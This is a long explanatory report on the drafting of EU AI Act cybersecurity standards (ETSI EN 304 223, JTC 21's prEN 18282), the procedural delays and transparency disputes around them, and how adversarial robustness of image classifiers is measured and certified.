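| Secure maintenance | 11 and 12 | Provide security updates where possible; log system and user actions |
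| Secure end of life | 13 | Delete data and configuration details securely |

Many of these provisions are easy to check. For example, developers must publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they share. A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. The tunnel provider could use one to confirm that its downloaded image model is the version the developer released. The check would not help if the developer had poisoned the model before release, since the hash would match the poisoned file.

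The standard is much less precise about adversarial examples. One provision requires developers and operators to ensure their systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but specifies no threat model or pass mark. In a harmonised standard, this provision would probably fail the Commission's condition that criteria be objectively verifiable.

ETSI supports the standard with two companion documents. TR 104 128 is a guide with implementation examples, and TS 104 216 contains advice on evaluating systems against the standard. In an announcement published by IoT Insider, ETSI promised a further report, TR 104 159, which would apply the principles to generative AI and to problems such as deepfakes.

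### Why EN 304 223 has no legal effect under the AI Act

The letters "EN" mean that EN 304 223 is a full European standard. National standards organisations voted to approve it and had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. A company might reasonably assume that a European standard on AI cybersecurity counts as evidence of compliance with the EU's AI law.

EN 304 223 gives no presumption of conformity because it is not a harmonised standard. ETSI (2025) acknowledged, in a report comparing the AI Act with ETSI's work programme, that a standards body "cannot simply choose to publish" a harmonised standard, and the Commission did not address its request for the Act to ETSI. EN 304 223 has no annex matching its provisions to the Act's requirements, and it lists the Act only among references that "may be useful". The Estonian standards catalogue gives "None" under "Directives or regulations" for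 the standard.

A provider can still use EN 304 223 as part of its own evidence, just as it could use an in-house method. The standard could be awkward evidence on one point, because ETSI tells operators to choose security controls based partly on their "corporate risk tolerance", which is not how risk is measured under the Act.

ETSI's publicity does not always make the legal position clear. In January 2026, for example, ETSI (2026) announced another specification, TS 104 008, as "aligned with the EU AI Act". The specification describes a method for checking compliance automatically and continuously as a system changes. "Aligned" has no legal meaning, though it may be a fair description of the content.

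### ETSI's place outside the request

The European Commission may address a standardisation request to "one or several" of the three European standardisation organisations, as it told the Ombudsman. The Commission dropped ETSI from the AI Act request during 2022, and the final decision of 2025 does not give a reason.

ETSI's membership may have contributed to its omission. Companies join ETSI directly, whereas in CEN and CENELEC they work through national bodies. The title page of an ETSI white paper from early 2023, *ETSI Activities in the field of Artificial Intelligence* (Mueck, Forbes and colleagues, 2023), lists employees of Intel, Huawei, NEC, Ericsson and John Deere among the authors. ActuIA, a French AI news site, reported ETSI's omission together with the Commission's standardisation strategy of February 2022. The strategy came with the proposal for that year's amendment on who may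 accept requests.

Membership cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the Commission was evidently willing to have ETSI write harmonised standards on the security of products in general. In February 2025 it addressed the request for the Cyber Resilience Act to CEN, CENELEC and ETSI together (European Commission, *Commission Implementing Decision of 3.2.2025 on a standardisation request*, 2025).

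For the AI Act, ETSI is a contributor. The European Commission requires CEN and CENELEC to take ETSI's work into account "where appropriate", notably on cybersecurity, specifications for particular sectors and testing. They must "endeavour" to set up suitable cooperation with ETSI and must describe in their reports how they have used its work. These duties are weak, because CEN and CENELEC could read EN 304 223, decide that none of it was appropriate, report this and still satisfy the Commission's request.

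Under the request's rule on bare references, JTC 21 also cannot just cite EN 304 223 in its own standard. It must include in that standard the text of any ETSI provision that is to count towards the presumption of conformity.

The organisations have described the arrangement differently. Cadzow told a workshop in May 2025 that ETSI "has not been invited to address" the request, but that its output was "still valid to the AI Act". He added that TS 104 223 and ETSI's other work matched most of the Act's requirements. At the same workshop, Hallensleben presented ETSI as a partner of Working Group 5 that provides input under "Mode 4", a form of cooperation between the organisations, while national standards bodies make the decisions. The accounts are compatible, because an organisation can supply useful text without having any say in whether the committee uses it.

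The Commission has kept its distance from the question of who does what, but it has more influence than it acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory in January 2025. It chose the addressees of the request, and its officials in the working groups continuously assess whether the drafts meet it, according to the secretariat's slides from the Council of the EU. In its reply to the Observatory, the European Commission (2025) said that it does not "interfere in their way of working", referring to CEN and CENELEC, and can only review their standards once they are drafted.

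While the Act was under negotiation, Bitkom, a German digital industry association, said it was "highly concerned" about ETSI's exclusion and predicted "very negative consequences" for a large part of European industry.

The timing gives the objection some support, since ETSI had finished a European standard on AI security five months before JTC 21 issued its draft for enquiry. But ETSI had an easier task, because it started from an existing code and did not have to meet the Commission's conditions on legal coverage and verifiable criteria. Adding ETSI to the request would not have removed those conditions. It would also have brought in another organisation with its own committees and procedures when, as the Joint Research Centre reported, committees were already struggling to agree on new projects and their scope. The clearer drawback of leaving ETSI out is duplication, since Europe will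 probably have two standards on AI cybersecurity, and only JTC 21's can help a provider show compliance with the AI Act.

### How one definition travelled

The groups' texts connect through borrowed definitions. Working Group 5 took its definition of data poisoning from SC 27, using definition 3.12 in the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 27090 and listing its changes in a source note. Working Group 5's draft also takes "attack", "confidentiality" and "integrity" from SC 27's ISO/IEC 27000, and "inference", the process by which a model reaches an output, from SC 42's ISO/IEC 22989. Because the working group copied the definitions into its own text, a provider can read the draft without buying the international standards.

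The SC 27 draft referred to an attacker who manipulates "data that the model uses to train to affect the AI system's behaviour". Working Group 5 changed this to "data used to train the model, affecting the AI system's behaviour", which replaced the attacker's purpose with the attack's effect. Suppose a contractor relabels ten white vans among a million training images to change the model's behaviour, but the finished model still detects white vans perfectly well. On a literal reading, this is data poisoning under SC 27's wording, because the contractor meant to change the model, but not under Working Group 5's, because the model did not change.

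| Text | Data covered | What makes it poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Training data | An attempt to manipulate the data |
| ISO/IEC 27090, 2025 draft | Training data, possibly more | Manipulation intended to affect behaviour |
| EN 304 223, December 2025 | Training data | Malicious data introduced to compromise performance or behaviour |
| prEN 18282, May 2026 | Training data, and data used during inference or retrieval | Manipulation that affects behaviour |

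Testers can observe an effect more easily than an intention, but the provider should look for poisoned data before it trains the model, when there is no effect to observe yet. The Act refers to attacks "trying to" manipulate the training data, and CEN-CENELEC repeats those words in the draft's scope. The draft's definition is therefore narrower than its scope. The working group could fix this by restoring the word "to".

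In another respect, the JTC 21 definition is wider than the Act's wording, because it includes the poisoning of data that a system uses while running. For example, if the tunnel system consulted a list of maintenance vehicles allowed to stop, an attacker might add his own number plate to it. The Act's phrase "training data set" does not cover this, although the general duty to resist tampering with a system's outputs does. The source note does not list these words among the changes, so either SC 27 had already included them or the working group forgot to record the addition. The extension seems compatible with the request's rules on definitions.

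Working Group 5 also added a note linking data poisoning to the older term "data manipulation". Bezombes and colleagues had suggested such a link in 2023 so that providers would realise that existing measures against data manipulation also help against poisoning. But the note takes its definition of data manipulation from ISO/IEC 19761, a standard for measuring the size of software. In that standard, the term means "any processing of the data" other than moving it in or out, which would include shrinking a camera image to save space. The note therefore equates an attack with ordinary computing and does not help providers find the relevant security measures.

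The source was already out of date when the draft appeared in May 2026. Working Group 5 cited the 2025 version of SC 27's text, although that text had reached the final-draft stage on 12 March under the title *Guidance for addressing security threats and compromises to artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC, 2026). ISO and the IEC have since published the finished standard, so the working group needs to check its definition against the final wording.

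## Why the drafts ran late and how the procedure was changed, 2023 to 2026

In 2024 the people running the work on the AI Act standards still expected to meet the Commission's original deadline of April 2025. Slides by Hilding and Fischer of Danish Standards, which provides JTC 21's secretariat, showed the standards being finished in early 2025. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported the "significant delays" that led the Commission to rewrite its request.

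In April 2025, Kroet reported for Euronews, in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*, that the work would run into 2026. CEN-CENELEC expected the first drafts during 2025, but each would then need editing, an assessment by the Commission, consultation and votes. By September 2025 the secretariat projected the first finished standards for the third or fourth quarter of 2026, in slides circulated by the Council of the EU. The high-risk requirements were then still due to apply in August 2026, so they could have taken effect before the standards meant to explain them were ready. *Making digital regulation work* (Kilian, 2025) estimated that AI providers needed at least 12 months to put the standards into practice and would get about six.

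The cybersecurity draft was then delayed again. According to the November edition of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), Working Group 5 had finished its discussions with the other groups and sent its text to the committee's leadership and the Commission for a preview before the enquiry. The Commission decided that the text needed a series of improvements before it could qualify as a harmonised standard. A month later, ETUC reported that the drafting team was comprehensively rewriting the text and hoped to have a new version before Christmas.

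| Draft | Step | Planned date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Adoption | 30 April 2025, later 31 August 2025 | Still a draft in December 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Comments on the rewritten text settled | End of January 2026 | Draft for enquiry issued in May 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2) | Adoption | 30 April 2025, later 31 August 2025 | Still in committee in December 2025 |
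| Accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2) | Start of enquiry | 11 February 2026 | Committee split robustness from accuracy during 2026 |

A later section follows the robustness draft after the split.

### Explanations for the delay

The secretariat told the Council in its slides that the drafts ran late because the standards are technically complex and the first of their kind, consensus takes time, and many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard.

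Novelty slowed the security work, because much of what the committee needed to know about measuring attacks on models was still being researched when it started. But novelty does not explain every delay, since international standards have covered quality management for decades and that draft was also late. The working group responsible for it did not agree on a draft until 14 October 2025, six weeks after the revised deadline.

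ETUC reported that Commission representatives at the committee's plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025 attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. The meeting had around 200 registered participants, but a committee can be large and still have too few people who understand both machine learning and the drafting of requirements. The Commission's explanation also fits the secretariat's remark about newcomers. In December the group writing the standard on datasets was still asking for more contributions. The secretariat had also asked national bodies to support their new experts and to make sure that comments were of high quality and reflected a national consensus, which suggests that some comments were poor or lacked that consensus.

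The risk management standard is the clearest example of how long consensus can take. In December 2025 its working group was completing a review of more than 400 "reconsideration requests". Two months earlier, the same group had agreed unanimously on the quality management draft under the same rules. Consensus seems slow mainly where experts disagree about the substance, and a different voting rule would not have removed those disagreements.

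The secretariat did not blame the late legal text, although the timeline would support that explanation. The AI Act appeared in the Official Journal in July 2024, 14 months after the Commission's first request and nine months before the original deadline. Until then the committee was drafting standards for a law that could still change. Working Group 5, for example, could not be sure that it would have to deal with model poisoning or confidentiality attacks. The late text explains why the committee missed the first deadline, but it is a less convincing explanation for the second, because by then the committee had had the final text for more than a year.

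The Commission also sent drafts back. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft harmonised standard for the Act, using the checklist they would later apply to the finished documents. The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman listed three main problems, which editing alone would not fix: the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Although Commission officials attend the working groups, the cybersecurity draft still fell short nine months after the review.

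The rewrite is the best-documented cause of that draft's delay in 2026. The working group thought its text was nearly ready for enquiry in November, but the enquiry draft appeared about six months later. The Commission had a reasonable motive for intervening early, because when it relied on outside consultants to assess standards in other fields, it often discovered serious defects only when a standard was offered for citation. At Copenhagen it therefore promised to assess every requested AI standard before the enquiry.

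International standards saved CEN and CENELEC less time than they had hoped. In September 2024 ETUC reported that JTC 21 had declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and the IEC. The Commission separately examined ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, as a possible basis for the quality management requirements in Article 17 of the Act. It ruled the standard unsuitable because its meaning of "risk" and the purpose of its management system differ fundamentally from the Act's, so JTC 21 had to write its own standard, EN 18286. CEN and CENELEC nevertheless put ISO/IEC 42001 out for enquiry in November 2025 for adoption as a European standard. Providers may therefore end up with two European standards on managing AI, only one of which helps them comply with the Act.

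Much of the delay also came from an original deadline that was never realistic, although CEN and CENELEC accepted it. EN 18286 appeared 38 months after the first request, within the three to four years that CMS had said most standards take.

### The October 2025 measures

The Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee the organisations' standards programmes, intervened twice in autumn 2025. On 30 September they stopped registering new JTC 21 projects that had no direct link to the Commission's request. The freeze lasts until the requested standards have been through enquiry and the working groups have dealt with the resulting comments.

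The second decision, taken at a meeting on 14–16 October, was much more controversial. The boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of "already-active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a standard to go straight to publication after a positive enquiry, without a formal vote. The aim was to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026.

Under the new arrangement, the small group completes the text, which the working group would normally write. The working group receives it "for information and final comments" before the enquiry, which is unchanged.

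Dropping the formal vote saves at least eight weeks. Comments from a positive enquiry can wait for the next version of the standard, which CEN-CENELEC said JTC 21 would begin preparing immediately after publication.

Suppose a draft told the provider of the road-tunnel system to test it against printed patterns, but only in daylight. A national body might comment during the enquiry that tunnels are dark. If the draft passed anyway and the comment were held over for a later version, a provider could follow the published standard without testing the system in the dark. Once the Commission had cited the standard, that provider would still benefit from the presumption of conformity until a new version replaced it. The Commission's assessment might catch the error, but only if officials spotted it themselves or took notice of the comment.

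The committee seems to have kept more of the usual procedure than the boards required. The timetable presented in Copenhagen still included meetings to resolve comments, with strict time limits. The September freeze also assumes that working groups will finish resolving comments after each enquiry.

CEN and CENELEC did not name the six drafts, so it is uncertain whether those on cybersecurity and robustness were among them. At least eight requested drafts were unfinished when the quality management text was ready: risk management, conformity assessment, cybersecurity, the two parts of the trustworthiness framework, datasets, bias and computer vision. The working group for the framework's second part, on accuracy and robustness, had only recently settled its scope. By December ETUC described the pace as "significantly speeding up", which is consistent with a drafting group having joined the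 work but also with ordinary deadline pressure. The cybersecurity draft is less likely to have been one of the six, because the Commission already had it for preview by November. The "drafting team" that then rewrote it may have been the working group's own editors.

### The project leaders' objection

Several of the people leading individual standards objected within days. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reported on 23 October that they had written to CEN and CENELEC asking them to restore the normal consensus procedure. They argued that handing the most delayed drafts to "handpicked experts" broke the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation. CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) reported that several committee members had warned that the measures could undermine consensus.

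CEN and CENELEC answered that the departure was "exceptional", according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say*. In their public statement they also called it temporary and said they had consulted the "Annex III organisations". These are four EU-funded bodies that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers in standardisation. They said that the drafting group would only help to consolidate the texts and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone.

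This reply is fairly strong on the enquiry but weak on the drafting. CEN and CENELEC did not explain in the statement who would choose the experts, or what would happen if a working group disliked the text it received. An expert who can only send "final comments" has less influence than one whose sustained opposition can hold up a draft. The loss is greatest for groups such as consumer organisations and trade unions, which get much of their influence from taking part in the drafting and, unlike national bodies, cannot vote against the text at the enquiry.

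ETUC reported that JTC 21's chair worked with the leaders of the working groups and projects on an implementation plan that took the experts' concerns into account, but its newsletter gave no details of the compromise.

### EN 18286 on the faster route

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first requested standard to reach enquiry after the boards' decision. Its working group agreed on the text on 14 October 2025, the day the boards' meeting began, so it did not need a special drafting group. Its progress can therefore show only how well the quicker route from enquiry to publication works.

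| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Unanimous agreement in the working group | 14 October 2025 |
| End of enquiry | 22 January 2026 |
| Approval | 11 June 2026 |
| Adoption and publication | July 2026 |
| Commission decision citing the standard takes effect | 14 October 2026 |

It is unclear whether CEN and CENELEC skipped the formal vote. The catalogue entry for the standard, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives its stage on 11 June as "Closure of Vote - Formal Approval". That could mean members held a formal vote, or it could be the catalogue's standard label for approval. The 20 weeks between the end of the enquiry and approval were long enough for an eight-week ballot.

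The wording changed during those weeks, so the committee evidently did not leave every improvement for the next version. The scope in the enquiry draft covered organisations that provide AI systems in general. The catalogue's later description adds that the standard is primarily for organisations that place high-risk systems on the market or put them into service.

Citation also took time. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) predicted that the Commission would publish the reference later that year. The citation took effect exactly a year after the working group's agreement. It concerns Article 17 and does not help a provider comply with Article 15.

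EN 18286 took about eleven and a half months to go from enquiry to citation, which is quick for European standardisation. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the cybersecurity draft in April or May 2027, after the current request expires. That estimate is probably optimistic, because EN 18286 deals with a familiar subject and started its enquiry with unanimous support.

### Who takes part

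The argument over the drafting group was partly about who controls the text, which campaigners had been questioning for most of the year. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of JTC 21, of whom 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, or 55% together. Almost a quarter of these came from American companies.

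The questionnaire that the Commission cited in reply came from the committee's own inclusiveness group and found a majority outside industry. The two counts may have produced conflicting majorities because they covered different people or classified them differently. A self-employed consultant could count as an "independent" in the questionnaire and as industry in the Observatory's figures. The Observatory's total was also well below the roughly 200 experts that the committee's chair reported a few months later.

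Neither count measures influence, because a company that pays three engineers to attend every meeting will usually shape a text more than a charity whose single expert attends when she can. The European Commission acknowledged that cost and the length of the process make it hard for the Annex III organisations to contribute. The EU funds this work, including on average €1.37 million a year for the consumer body ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC, but these sums cover all their standardisation work, not just AI.

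Kilian, a board member of the German AI Association, listed unequal participation and influence in the committees among the main problems for AI providers, and warned that standards could become a barrier to entry for start-ups.

In its defence, the Commission argued that the work needs deep technical knowledge, much of which is found in industry, and that companies will be the main users of the standards. It also pointed to the roles of other groups. The small-business organisation SBS leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and ANEC has experts in every working group, including the one on cybersecurity. These roles carry real influence, which makes it hard to describe JTC 21 as closed to everyone but large companies. But the Commission has also complained of a shortage of technical experts, so it cannot easily treat the number of non-industry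 members as proof of balance unless enough of them can argue about test methods.

Academics quoted in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* proposed a larger change. Alongside the standards bodies' work, the Commission would write its own technical rules, called common specifications, through a more open and participatory process.

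### Who can see the work

Outsiders struggle to check any of these claims because the committee works largely in private. Under CEN and CENELEC rules, working documents should not leave the bodies involved. The committee's online platform shows no affiliation for experts other than the national standards body that appointed them.

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of one working group. The Commission replied in August that it did not hold documents showing the affiliations and did not receive agendas and minutes directly. It later told the Ombudsman that five officials from its AI Act compliance unit, and a few others, had access to JTC 21's folders on the platform. The two statements are compatible, but the Commission does little to help the public when it says it does not hold documents that its officials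 can read.

The Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. She opened an inquiry on 26 September with 13 questions, set out in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The Commission had told the Observatory that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court held that the Commission must subject the making of harmonised standards to "detailed monitoring". In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and found an overriding public interest in access to them.

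In its reply of February 2026, the Commission accepted that it had a "central role" before, during and after the drafting, but maintained that the technical content is a matter for CEN and CENELEC. It conceded very little on access. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited in the Official Journal, so the Court's ruling does not extend to drafts, minutes or agendas. It said that publishing these would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, and that it would have to refuse. It also rejected the Observatory's proposal to apply the rules for the Commission's own expert groups. Those rules exclude people with conflicts of interest, which would shut out the companies that build AI systems.

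That last point is persuasive on conflicts of interest, but the Observatory also wanted affiliations made public, and naming an engineer's employer would not stop the engineer from taking part. The Commission said only that the effect of disclosure on CEN and CENELEC's business model would need to be assessed. In April 2026 Anjinho accepted that the reply had clarified how the Commission monitors the work, but not what it could do to make the process more open. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* also noted that the Court had never decided whether the public interest in disclosure extends to minutes and lists of participants. Anjinho asked to meet Commission officials about both issues.

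The European Ombudsman closed her inquiry on 25 November 2026 with no finding of maladministration, and two days later announced the decision under the title *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The title sounds firmer than the outcome. The decision encouraged the Commission to use "the means at its disposal" to make the standards bodies more transparent, and added a series of suggestions, which are not binding. The Commission has some means to do this, since it helps to fund CEN and CENELEC and requires them to report on who takes part. People outside the committee can read the draft cybersecurity standard sent out for enquiry in May 2026, but not the minutes that would show which tests the experts considered and why they rejected them.

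## What experiments show about measuring adversarial robustness

Drafters of a test for adversarial examples can draw on more than ten years of experiments, mostly on image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "car" or "empty road". Researchers favour these models because it is possible to alter a picture by a small, exactly measured amount and see whether the assigned class changes.

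### Robust accuracy

Ordinary accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every permitted change of size up to a limit, written ε (epsilon). If f is the model, x an image, y its correct class and δ a change to the image, the image counts as robust when

f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

One harmful change disqualifies an image, even if a million others do nothing.

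The bars around δ stand for its size, and a robust accuracy figure means little unless the tester says how they measured that size. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single colour value. Under a limit of 8/255, an attacker can shift every value in the picture by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest, which is hard to see. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it allows a few large changes or many small ones. With an ℓ2 limit of 1, the attacker could move one value by all 255 steps or 1,000 values by 8 steps each.

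### Why attacks and proofs give different numbers

A tester cannot try every permitted change. Even a 32-by-32-pixel image has 3,072 colour values, and within a limit of 8/255 each can take up to 17 settings. The number of possible combinations has almost 3,800 digits.

Testers therefore search for harmful changes. The usual method, projected gradient descent, starts from a random permitted change and computes the gradient, which shows how to adjust each colour value to increase the model's error. It takes a small step in that direction, pulls the result back inside the limit if necessary, and repeats the process, sometimes thousands of times. If the model's answer becomes wrong, the tester has an altered image that anyone can check, but a failed search doesn't prove that no such image exists.

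*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), which proposes an attack that alters only a few pixels, defines robust accuracy as the percentage of images "correctly classified and not broken". The robust accuracy that researchers report from such tests is an upper bound, because a stronger attack gives a lower figure for the same model.

A mathematical proof gives a lower bound on a model's robustness. Verification software typically calculates a region that contains every output the model could produce for the permitted versions of an image. If the whole region lies within the correct class, the image is safe. But the region is usually larger than necessary, so the software may fail to prove that a safe image is safe. Exact methods avoid this problem but can take impractically long. As *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes, verifying such properties is NP-hard,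 which means that no known method is fast in every case. For large networks, evaluators usually rely on the approximate method.

Suppose a tester has 1,000 images. The model still classifies 550 of them correctly after an attack, and a verifier proves 410 safe. The true robust accuracy lies between 41% and 55%, and the status of 140 images is unknown. A better attack might lower the upper bound to 50%, and a better verifier might raise the lower bound to 45%, without any change to the model.

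Verification can leave a wide range of possible values for a network's robustness. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six image classifiers, each checked on 10,000 images with up to 1,000 seconds per image. One of them correctly classified 85.37% of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. At an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255, the verifier proved 60.28% of the images safe and ran out of time on 14.33%, so the true share of safe images was between 60.28% and 74.61%. For another network, trained and tested at 8/255, the range was much narrower, from 35.49% to 36.83%, but its ordinary accuracy was 57.19%. Researchers can measure robustness quite precisely if they train a network to be easy to verify, but such a network may be too inaccurate to be useful.

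### Certification by randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier around an ordinary model, called the base classifier, without analysing the inside of the network. The new classifier makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the base classifier on all of them and returns the most frequent answer. The noise is much larger than the attacker's change and tends to mask it.

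Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change with an ℓ2 size below R can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

- R is the certified radius around the image.
- σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the noise added to each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- pA is the probability that the base classifier gives the most frequent answer on a noisy copy.
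- pB is the same probability for the second most frequent answer.
- Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28.

With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.32.

The proof is based on the worst possible base classifier. When an attacker shifts the image, all the noisy copies shift with it. Among all base classifiers that give the leading answer on 90% of the original copies, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Its share of votes for that answer falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function. A shift of 0.32 is 1.28 times σ, so the share falls from 90% to 50%, the point at which the answer can flip. The proof requires no assumptions about how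 the base classifier works, so it applies to networks of any size.

Nobody can calculate pA exactly in practice, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, using a cautious lower bound that left at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. This took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a much harder dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their method certified 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, with an ordinary accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 2, it certified 19%, with an ordinary accuracy of 57%.

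The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so a provider would also have to use the noisy voting in the product. With 100 noisy copies of each image, an answer took 0.15 seconds, but when Cohen and colleagues limited the risk of a wrong vote to 0.1%, the classifier gave no answer for 12% of images. An attacker can make this happen more often, even with changes smaller than the certified radius. If the road-tunnel system from earlier examples used smoothing, it would need a safe response to "no answer", such as alerting an operator.

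More recent versions remove the noise with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, before a ready-made classifier processes the picture. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues found that the cleaned pictures still differ from the ones the classifier learned from. They trained the classifier to cope with these errors and achieved the best certified accuracy up to then on three standard sets of images, including ImageNet. Smoothing can still greatly reduce ordinary accuracy. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), the starting classifier was right on 88.6% of ImageNet pictures, while one smoothed version was right on 70%, 60% or 48%, depending on the noise level.

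### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only changes that are small in the chosen distance. Suppose the printed pattern on the back of the van takes up 40 by 40 pixels of the tunnel camera's picture and shifts all three colour values of each pixel by 200 steps. Its ℓ2 size is about 54, roughly 170 times the radius of 0.32 in the example above. The certificate would still be correct, but the tunnel operator could learn nothing from it about the pattern's effect. Nor would it cover a rotated camera or a shadow across the road if they changed the pixel values enough.

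Certificates for different distances are also hard to compare. In the usual ℓ∞ test on ImageNet, an attacker can change every colour value by up to four steps. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, such a change can have an ℓ2 size of about 6, far larger than the radii Cohen and colleagues certified.

A certificate guarantees that the model's answer stays the same for images near the one it receives, but not that the answer is right. An attacker may already have altered the image. If a large change has turned "van" into "empty road", the wrong answer may still be certified with a large radius. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes a "Shadow Attack" that Ghiasi and colleagues designed against certified defences. Successful attacks of this kind do not disprove the mathematics, but they show why a buyer shouldn't take "certified" to mean "secure".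 A certificate of this kind also does not cover poisoned training data or a stolen model.

### Published defences that failed later tests

Most defences come with experiments instead of proofs, and many of those experiments turned out to be too weak. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose the nine that relied on experiments and were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. They kept to each paper's own limit on how much an input could be changed, so that they did not make the task easier.

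Seven of the nine defences worked by disrupting the gradient that the usual attacks follow. Some added a processing step that has no usable gradient, and others made the model behave randomly. Harmful changes still existed, but the attacks could no longer find them. Athalye and colleagues bypassed the processing step by running it as normal but substituting a simpler function when they calculated the gradient. They dealt with randomness by averaging the gradient over many runs.

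The attacks completely defeated six of the seven defences that spoiled the gradient, reducing their accuracy to between 0% and 9%. They partly defeated the seventh, which kept 55% accuracy. The other two defences did not spoil the gradient and used adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model to classify them correctly. The better of these two kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of about 8/255, which did not contradict the claims made for it.

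After this, researchers routinely tested their defences with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the specific defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether these tests were good enough. They selected 13 defences from three leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea. Almost all of the original papers had included an adaptive attack. They defeated all 13, mostly with simpler attacks than those in the original papers, and in most cases reduced accuracy to that of an undefended model. They contacted the team behind each defence, and all but one, which did not reply, agreed that the attacks worked.

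The result shows that expert authors, with every reason to test thoroughly, and expert reviewers could both miss a weakness that another team then found with well-known tools. A provider's in-house test of its own product deserves at least as much suspicion as those published evaluations. The 13 defences were not a random sample, so the result doesn't show that every defence of the period was worthless.

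Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of a spoiled gradient. One is that random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Another is that accuracy does not fall when the attacker is allowed to make larger changes. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, showed that the signs do not identify every case, so a test based on them cannot be conclusive. Athalye and colleagues had already warned of this. A standard could easily include the five signs as a checklist for providers, and an assessor could easily check the answers, but some weak defences would pass.

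Tramèr and colleagues also concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have defeated all 13 defences. That conclusion may be weaker now because of AI agents. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second in the 2026 verification competition. An agent that can help write a leading verifier can probably also help tailor attacks. This would make it easier for providers to test their systems thoroughly and for others to attack them.

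### Results in 2025 and 2026

Many researchers now compare defences on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers. It uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) calls AutoAttack the de facto standard. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared ordinary models with all 186 robust models in four RobustBench rankings. The table shows the most robust model in each ranking. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

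| Images and limit | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best ordinary accuracy of any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

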